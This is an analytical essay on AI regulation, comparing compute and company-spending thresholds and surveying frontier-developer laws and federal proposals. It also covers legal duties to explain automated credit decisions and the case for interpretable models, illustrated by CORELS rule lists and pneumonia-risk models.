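A computation threshold is a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations, but developers can estimate the figure before training, and for years more computation tended to produce a more capable model. Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, argue that the proxy is getting worse. In the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons before it answers. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models also do better on many tasks when given more time to compute each answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that computation.

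The operations are hard to count. In a made-up example, a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the training run that produces a model, 1.5 × 10^25 on an earlier failed run, and 1 × 10^25 on generating artificial training text. The total exceeds 10^26 only if it includes all three, so two states that both set their threshold at 10^26 could disagree about whether the model is over it.

Legislators could instead use a capability threshold, which is based directly on a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan see two difficulties. Experts still disagree about which capabilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them, particularly during training. And if the law applies to a developer only once it discovers a dangerous capability, the developer has a reason not to look for one. The second difficulty is much smaller if the law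 covers the developer anyway and the test result determines only which precautions it must take.

### Rules on large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work on the most capable AI.

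Ball and Ramakrishnan think a leading AI developer resembles a bank, because it constantly modifies its models and combines them with other software. US law regulates medicines largely one product at a time, because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial firms as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

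A rule on companies can also address dangers that do not come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its security. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below a computation threshold. A law on companies could require the developer to report regularly on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems, including unreleased ones. Regulators would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

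Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be. At the mild end, developers would only have to disclose information. At the strict end, the government would license and constantly inspect them, as it does nuclear power stations.

Critics of limits on use argue that deception and similar risks do not originate with the user, and that legislators cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. They also argue that rules on use can burden far more people. They cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because it influences who sees the advertisement.

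They describe this employer as a small business, but by their own account the bill exempted small businesses, so the example fits a larger firm better. The example is also mainly an objection to the bill's broad definition of a decision. A narrower definition, or an exemption like the AI Act's for minor preparatory tasks, would remove many of the absurd cases.

In their entity-based proposal, Ball and Ramakrishnan do not consider how to regulate specialised systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and they accept that some limits on use may be justified. So their argument gives little reason to abandon the rules on hiring tools. They also acknowledge that companies might split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be obvious.

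A more serious problem is that spending measures a company's size, not the danger of what it builds. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, many organisations that spend less than $1 billion will have them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they don't have a very good answer for models behind the frontier.

### What the law now requires of developers

The EU and three US states have passed laws that bind developers of general-purpose models directly.

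| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | any developer that puts one on the EU market | document the model; inform companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | developers of the most capable models, by presumption those above 10^25 operations | also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | August 2025 |
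| California, SB 53 | developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties reserved for those with revenue above $500 million | publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
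| Illinois, SB 315 | large frontier developers | similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

The maximum fine in New York is $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

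California's SB 53 combines a threshold for the model with one for the company. Before it passed, Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that such a mixed design could be a sensible intermediate step. The law also touches on the fourth harm in the table by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

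These American laws mainly produce information. Each developer writes its own safety framework, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. California can fine a large developer that breaks its published framework, but SB 53 gives the state no power to stop the company from training or releasing a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of recommendations for federal law, would add regular risk reports and independent evaluation. It would let federal law override state law only on the safety functions that the federal law covers.

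### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers build and how they test them, and that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train their models. This is almost the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's view that safety is not a property of the model.

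Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes a proposal under which developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deploying one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with access much like an employee's. The government could block any training, internal deployment or release that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

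The fourth principle is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities without human involvement. Developers would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. The fifth would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also proposes stricter controls on chip exports to China.

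David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that only established companies can afford to follow (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). When Amodei called for a slowdown earlier, Sacks had asked why the companies needed government permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He told CBS News in September that fear of AI was becoming "a panic".

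People who want more regulation distrust the companies too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. Karpf worries that the industry will end up regulating itself.

The charge of regulatory capture is more plausible for some of the principles than for others. Testing and embedded evaluators would cost Anthropic money, and a high threshold could spare start-ups. But a limit on the whole industry's pace could preserve the lead of whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect. A rule that benefits its author may still reduce a real risk, so legislators have to judge each rule's effects as well as the motives behind it.

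Amodei answers the question about permission by arguing that one company's restraint does not bind its competitors, and a single defector can endanger the public. Anthropic has introduced a voluntary 14-day wait before a new model may do research on improving future models, and has delayed training its next model from November to January. The voluntary wait is much shorter than 60 days, which fits his claim that competition limits what a company will do alone but does not prove it.

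The proposals also may not become law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

### When the government is the user

Governments normally enforce limits on use against others, but they also use AI themselves, including in war and policing. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Where the law sets no limit, a developer may try to set one in its contract.

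Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could compromise national security.

Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith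 Freehills Kramer (2026).

The government can reasonably argue that voters can remove a president but not a software supplier, and that an army cannot easily plan around a company that might object to an operation. But if the company may not set limits, and Congress has not set them, the department that wants to use the system decides for itself what is acceptable. A statute would solve this better than a contract, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose. According to Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei's proposals of June 2026 included legal limits on domestic autonomous weapons and safeguards around government use of AI.

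The appeals ruling also complicates rules on developers. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Developers need some of that ability to correct a faulty model or cut off a user who is misusing it. A military customer may therefore see a threat in the same control that a safety regulator wants the developer to keep.

### How supporters of limits on use reply

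Supporters of limits on use can answer that rules on developers also fail to stop criminals. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and train it to stop refusing requests. An audit in Illinois will not stop a criminal who uses a model downloaded from elsewhere. The business committee notes that such models are difficult to control once released, that Chinese developers publish a growing number of them, and that most leading models come from the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction.

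This reply is strong for cyberattacks and fake nude images, where one unguarded model is enough to do the harm. Developer rules can still make the newest models harder to misuse, and a rule that applies before release can stop a company from publishing weights it could never recall. For biased hiring, the copying of weights is a reason to prefer limits on use, because the employer has the same duties whether it rents a model or downloads one. The reply is much weaker against rules on internal use, which concern a known company and a model it still holds. A security rule for the developer would address the risk that somebody steals that model.

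Supporters of limits on use also reply that thresholds go out of date quickly. A Lawfare essay warns that the definitions in current AI bills may not fit later models. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same complaint about thresholds based on training computation, so the supporters are right on that point. Spending thresholds should last longer, and the companies most likely to use their own models to build successors are also among the biggest spenders. But any threshold will miss a cheap model good enough for a cyberattack. Lists of uses also go out of date. The EU had to add its ban on nudification apps two years after it passed the AI Act.

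Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to build defences at the places attackers target. A hospital, for example, can repair known flaws in its software, restrict what each account can reach and keep copies of its records offline. These measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. Ball and Ramakrishnan also favour massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous capabilities spread, though they expect defenders to need frontier models themselves. The weakness of this approach is speed. The business committee observes that finding flaws with AI protects a service only if its operator can identify the affected systems and install the repairs, and an attacker may exploit the flaws first.

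Defending the targets of an attack is less useful against the other harms. A schoolgirl cannot protect her photographs from a nudification app, nor can a job applicant protect herself from a biased ranking. Better security at hospitals and banks would limit what an escaped model could break into, but it would not bring the model back under control. When a company uses a model to build its successor, the company needs to defend its own systems.

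## The case for a legal duty to explain decisions

A duty to explain decisions is meant for the people those decisions affect. It offers no protection against a hacker or an AI model that has escaped human control. EU and US law already impose the duty for most consumer loans. It has several purposes, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

### What an explanation is for

One purpose of the duty is to let Dana contest the refusal. Suppose she never missed the payment, and a phone company confused her with another customer. She can object only if she knows the bank relied on that record. She needs to know which facts about her the bank used and roughly how they counted, but not the model's mathematics.

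Dana may also want to know how to get the loan next time. It would help her most to learn that her application would have succeeded if her debts had been 22 per cent of her income. Hearing about the missed payment would help her less if it is real, because she can only wait for it to drop out of the two-year period. Learning that the model lowered her score because of her age would not help her with a new application, but it would matter most if she wanted to complain of discrimination.

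Explanations might expose faults that affect many people, though a single refusal letter seldom does. If a model gives women worse scores, each woman refused receives a plausible reason, such as her debts or a short time in her job. Only someone who compares thousands of decisions can see the pattern. The duty to explain may still deter discrimination. When Congress added it to US credit law in 1976, the Senate committee argued that creditors would stop discriminating only if they knew they would have to explain their decisions.

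Finally, the duty makes somebody answerable. A bank that has to state its reasons cannot just blame the computer. Accountability requires the bank to have a reason it is willing to defend, such as that people with heavy debts often fail to repay, and Dana to know who is responsible for the decision.

A letter that helps an applicant can also make discrimination harder to detect. "Reduce your debts to 22 per cent of your income" may be true and helpful even if the model also penalises Dana for her origin, and she would be less likely to suspect the penalty after receiving such practical advice.

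### Who must explain what

Five laws show how much the duty varies.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | significant decisions based solely on automated processing | on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved"; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
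| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | on request, an explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond and a review | November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III | an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 or December 2027 (see below) |
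| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | refusals of credit and similar decisions, with or without AI | the specific principal reasons | 1970s |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | unfavourable decisions that an automated system materially influenced | within 30 days, the system's role and how to use one's rights | January 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR bans fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

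A right to an explanation of a particular decision appears only in the preamble, in recital 71, and not in the binding articles, so lawyers argued for years about whether it existed. The word "solely" also leaves a large gap, since bank staff still make most lending decisions with a model's help. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), both about credit scores, partly settled these issues.

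### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in court as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit reference agency. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered false. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions.

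In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, would not have owed OQ an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

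The ruling puts the duty on the company that has the information. It also makes it harder to avoid the duty through a common arrangement in which one company calculates the score, another decides, and each refers the applicant to the other. But the duty depends on how the lender uses the score. A bank that gives real weight to other evidence may not be drawing strongly on the score, and the agency would then have no duty under Article 22.

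### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the second case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency owed CK a better explanation. Vienna's city administration, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK went to court again. An expert appointed by that court thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had produced by the same rule over twelve months,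 so that CK could check the answer.

Courts had disagreed about how much detail such explanations need. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that a Dutch appeal court and an Austrian one required only the weight of each factor across all cases. These weights can mislead an individual. In Górski's example, income carries half the weight overall, but one applicant fails because of her credit history.

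The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The agency must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain even a complex model. For credit profiles, the judges suggested that a national court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

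This suggestion does not fully fit the ruling's reasoning. The judges said the main purpose of the explanation was to let people contest the decision, but a counterfactual is more useful for making a new application. Dana would learn that she would have got the loan with lower debts, but she would not learn about a false record of a missed payment. She would have to find that record through her separate right to a copy of her data. The words "actually applied" may be harder to satisfy, because they require the explanation to be true of the model, and post hoc methods do not always produce explanations that are.

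CK's case also shows how slow the right is to enforce. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the EU Court of Justice's judgment, which a Vienna court then had to apply.

### Newer rights in the EU

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive closes the gap left by "solely". Since 20 November 2026, under the national laws that implement it, a borrower can demand an explanation whenever the assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer made the final decision. Article 18(8) requires the lender to explain the "logic and risks" of the processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. Górski finds these terms vague, since "logic" could mean anything from the fact that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. National courts will probably turn to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because it interprets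 similar words in the GDPR.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends a right to explanation beyond credit. It covers every area in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and it also applies when a person makes the decision using the system's output. It does not apply where another EU law already provides the right, so Górski concludes that it adds nothing for credit scoring. Article 86 could matter more to the applicant whom the bank's hiring tool ranked 21st out of 600, if an employee read the ranking before rejecting her.

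It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the 2026 delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the delayed sections include the rule for classifying systems as high-risk, so an employer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027, and that nobody can claim an explanation before then.

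### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have been explaining refusals for about half a century. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, prohibits vague reasons, so a bank may not simply write that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

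The duty applies equally to a points table, an opaque model and a loan officer's judgement. It is also undemanding, because the official commentary on Regulation B lets a creditor name a factor, such as "length of employment", without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied the rule to opaque models. It told lenders in a circular that a model's complexity was no defence, and that they could not lawfully use a model that left them unable to give specific reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned them not to tick the nearest reason on the official sample form when the real reason was something else.

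The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The duty did not change, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, and refused applicants can sue without waiting for the regulator. But lenders no longer have an official statement that an unexplainable model is unlawful, so a bank may be more willing to risk using one.

### Colorado replaces its AI law

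Colorado's 2024 AI act was the first comprehensive state law of its kind. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), it imposed a duty of reasonable care on the developers and deployers of high-risk systems. It also required risk management and impact assessments, which businesses criticised as too broad. In May 2026 the state replaced the act with a new law. *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, by the law firm Lathrop GPM, describes the change as a shift towards transparency, disclosure and consumer rights.

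Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. An automated system must materially influence the decision, but it doesn't have to use AI or make the decision alone. Dana's bank would normally have to comply whichever of its two models it used, although it might avoid this by having staff calculate the points in an ordinary spreadsheet, which the law exempts.

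Deployers must give advance notice that they use such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. After an unfavourable decision, they have 30 days to describe the system's role in plain language and explain the affected person's rights. That person can correct false data but not "opinions, predictions, scores", and can have the decision reviewed by a trained employee with the power to change it. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and may not simply default to the system's output. The deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

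Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue. For the first budget year, legislators gave the department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need two-fifths of an extra employee.

The statute does not require deployers to give reasons for a decision, but the attorney general's draft rules of August 2026 would. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that deployers would have to state the principal reasons and that a general reference to "internal policies" would not be enough. The draft requirement resembles the federal rule for credit.

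The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, complains in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that several of the draft rules go beyond the statute and would be unworkable. The statute's text gives that complaint some support where reasons for decisions are concerned, because its list of disclosures does not include them. But the legislators also wrote that they wanted consumers to receive "meaningful and understandable information", and told the attorney general to clarify the details.

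The public could comment until at least 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, and the law requires final rules by 1 January 2027. Court rulings may also affect the law. PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026) notes that federal courts are examining the constitutional limits of state AI laws.

### Two notices for Dana

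Suppose Dana's bank uses its complex model and no employee takes part in the decision. If she lives in the EU and asks for an explanation under the GDPR, the bank could write:

> We refused your loan because our computer model estimated an 11 per cent risk that you would default. We lend only if the estimate is below 8 per cent. No employee took part in the decision. The model compares 300 facts about you with our records of past borrowers. We enclose the full list, with the entry we hold for each. Your debts, which take 30 per cent of your income, and one missed payment in the past two years raised your estimate most. If your debts had taken 22 per cent of your income and nothing else had changed, the estimate would have been below 8 per cent and we would have made the loan. You can ask an employee to reconsider the decision, give us your view and contest the result. If an entry in the list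 is wrong, we will correct it.

If she lives in Colorado and the bank refuses her in January 2027, the text of SB 26-189 by itself would require only something like this:

> We have refused your application for a personal loan because an automated system's estimate of your risk of default was too high. You can use the request form on our website to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. You can also ask for your personal data, correct anything inaccurate, and ask for a review by an employee with the authority to change the decision.

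Dana would learn from the Colorado letter that a system was involved, but the letter would not mention her debts or the missed payment. In practice she would learn more, because federal credit law also applies. The bank could send one combined notice and add reasons from the federal sample form, such as "excessive obligations in relation to income". A rejected job applicant has no comparable federal right to reasons. Unless the final rules require reasons, the applicant would receive only a letter like the Colorado one.

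### Explanation as the lighter option

In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the sponsors of SB 26-189 praised it for "not being onerous" on businesses. Explanation thus became the less burdensome alternative to a duty of care. That should worry anyone who supports explanations because they protect people, since the two duties serve different purposes.

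An impact assessment takes place before the system is used on any applicant, and a good one also protects people who never complain. A notice arrives after the refusal, and its effect depends on what the applicant does with it. Suppose a bank's biased model wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 30 of them request a review. Even if the reviewer corrects all 30 decisions, 970 wrongful refusals remain. Sending notices costs the bank about the same whether the model is fair or not, so the notices alone give it little reason to test the model.

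The old law might have disappointed its supporters too, because companies would have assessed their own systems and some would have treated the assessment as paperwork. The new law leaves discrimination law in place. Courts will divide fault between developers and deployers, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. But an applicant who suspects discrimination still has to prove it, and under the new law the bank may have no assessment for her lawyer to request.

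The delay to the EU's AI Act has created a similar, temporary imbalance. Borrowers can already demand explanations under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive, but the Act's testing and documentation duties for credit scoring do not start until December 2027.

### Trade secrets

Companies object that a good explanation would give away a valuable formula. Under the EU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data when giving access would compromise a trade secret. Protecting secrets may limit an explanation, but it should not lead to a refusal of all information.

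The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because the CJEU does not expect companies to send applicants their formulas. A competitor would learn very little about the other 299 inputs from one counterfactual about Dana's debts. SCHUFA, which had refused to tell OQ its weights, has since adopted a points table with published values and continues to sell scores. A company with a more complicated model may have more to lose from disclosure.

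Under the EU solution, the applicant has to trust that the authority understands what it is reviewing. Colorado lets the deployer judge its own trade secret claim, so a bank there may withhold a secret without showing it to anybody, as long as it tells Dana that it has withheld something.

### What legal experts thought of sample explanations

Even if companies disclose more, the methods for explaining opaque models may not produce what the law needs. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked people who work on AI and law to judge sample explanations of a bank's automated credit decision. The samples included feature attributions, like the one that gave Dana three percentage points for her debts, and comparisons with similar applicants who received a different result. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and interviewed six legal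 professionals.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on whether the samples complied with the GDPR were mixed, and the researchers could not identify any method that complied. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help a person exercise her rights, which is close to the test that the judges in Luxembourg adopted. The study also notes that the bank's interests may differ from the applicant's. If several explanations are available, a bank has a reason to choose the one that is hardest to challenge.

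The study had few participants, and the researchers selected them deliberately, so it cannot show what lawyers in general think, let alone how a court would rule. But the law requires explanations that Dana can understand, so it is still a bad sign that specialists struggled.

### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks such methods explain the wrong thing. Engineers developed them to find faults in models, and a bank that forwards their output to a customer formally complies with the law but doesn't help her. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. The parties to a court case want the facts, the applicable law and an argument that connects them, not an account of the judge's brain activity.

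He compares a credit score to the testimony of an expert witness. Polish judges usually follow the experts, but they cannot justify a judgment merely by saying that an expert decided the matter. A bank should likewise give Dana its own reasons for acting on the score. It might say that its lending rules and its legal duty to check affordability do not allow it to lend to someone with her debts and income. She could dispute that, but she could do little with an explanation like "three percentage points for your debts".

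This argument is strongest where the purpose is to hold someone accountable. If the bank's model lowers people's scores for living in a certain district, the bank may explain this accurately and still have no acceptable reason for refusing them. A duty to justify the decision would force the bank to defend its use of that factor or stop using it.

However, the comparison with judges has a weakness. A judge's written reasons constrain the judge, because a higher court can overturn a judgment whose reasons do not support it, but a bank's letter does not change how the model treats the next applicant. Górski suggests that language models could draft the justifications, constrained by a layer of logical rules, and concedes that a draft may only seem convincing. If the model refused Dana mainly because of her postcode, a fluent letter about her debts would be worse than a clumsy but accurate list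 of factors, because it would lead her to contest the wrong thing.

Under Górski's broad reading, the law requires a justification as well as a technical explanation, which reduces this danger. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which his paper does not discuss, also supports accurate explanations because it requires the bank to describe the procedure it actually applied, even if it has other good reasons for refusing her.

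## The case for requiring interpretable models, and what they cost in accuracy

Dana's bank needs a second piece of software to explain its opaque model, but not to explain its points table. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that banks, courts and hospitals should avoid needing such software by using interpretable models from the start. She also made the more disputed claim that doing so usually reduces accuracy only slightly or not at all.

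### An explanation as a second model

Rudin treats a post hoc explanation as a second model that approximates the first. If it matched the first perfectly, the bank could discard the original and use the explanation to decide on loans. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. If it matches the model for 90 per cent of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and Dana cannot tell which group she is in.

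An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different information. Suppose a model predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using only age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the US data Rudin has studied, so an imitation that uses race could match most of the predictions and wrongly suggest that the model uses race too. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions.

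This argument works better against explanations of a whole model than against a single counterfactual. If the bank tells Dana she would have got the loan with debts at 22 per cent of her income, it can check that claim by changing that one number and running the model again. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change that would reverse a decision differs from person to person, and because knowing it does not help anyone combine the model's output with facts the model lacks.

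COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1 per cent of them wrongly, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error, compared with about 3 per cent for a model with three inputs.

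### A rule list and an additive model

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits a person determines the prediction. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. A program called CORELS built the list from records in Broward County, Florida.

| Order | If the person is | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | male and aged 18 to 20 | arrest |
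| 2 | aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | arrest |
| 3 | anyone else with more than three prior offences | arrest |
| 4 | anyone else | no arrest |

The list predicts no arrest for a 22-year-old man with one prior offence, because none of the first three rules fits him. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record. His lawyer could object that the first rule depends only on his age and sex, not on anything he has done. An opaque model might treat him the same way without his lawyer finding out.

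CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of this sum:

> share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ (lambda), the amount of accuracy to give up for one fewer rule. CORELS picks the list with the lowest sum of its error rate and λ times its number of rules. Suppose a three-rule list is wrong in 34 per cent of cases and a ten-rule list in 30 per cent. With λ at 0.01, the sums are 0.37 and 0.40, so CORELS picks the short list. With λ at 0.005, they are 0.355 and 0.35, so it picks the long one. Many older programs added rules one at a time without looking for the best list overall, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would predict as well.

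In an additive model, each input makes its own contribution and the model adds them up. Dana's points table is a crude example. A more flexible one has a curve for each input instead of three bands, so it can distinguish debts of 22 per cent of income from debts of 38 per cent. Here is how such a model, again with invented numbers, might score her:

| Part of the score | Dana's value | Contribution |
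|---|---|---|
| Starting value for every applicant | | −2.94 |
| Share of income that goes to debts | 30% | +0.40 |
| Missed payments | one | +0.25 |
| Time with present employer | one year | +0.10 |
| Total | | −2.19 |

The model converts the total into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−total), which gives Dana a 10 per cent risk of default. If her debts took 22 per cent of her income, the debt curve might contribute 0.10 to the total instead of 0.40. Her risk would then be 7.7 per cent, just under the bank's limit of 8 per cent.

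Although this table looks like a feature attribution, the model used these numbers to calculate Dana's risk, so the explanation doesn't rely on a second model that could be wrong. Some additive models also have terms for pairs of inputs, since a missed payment, for example, is a worse sign in someone with heavy debts. A developer can show each of these terms as a coloured grid.

### The pneumonia patients

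In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the researchers rejected their most accurate models, which were neural networks.

On one dataset of pneumonia patients, a neural network predicted deaths with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. A program that learned readable rules was less accurate than the neural networks, but one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

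In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent them home, where they would have been in much greater danger.

The researchers knew several ways to correct how the network handled asthma, such as removing asthma as an input. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for instance, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

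Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained additive models on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again. The model that included pairs of inputs also gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more intensive care. Since each input has its own graph, a doctor can delete or redraw any graph that looks dangerous. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates such editing on a pneumonia model. The edit gives asthmatics an average risk, a cautious correction because their true risk may be higher.

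Caruana and colleagues also used AUC to compare how accurately several methods predicted pneumonia deaths and hospital readmissions within 30 days.

| Model | Type | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | interpretable | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | interpretable | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
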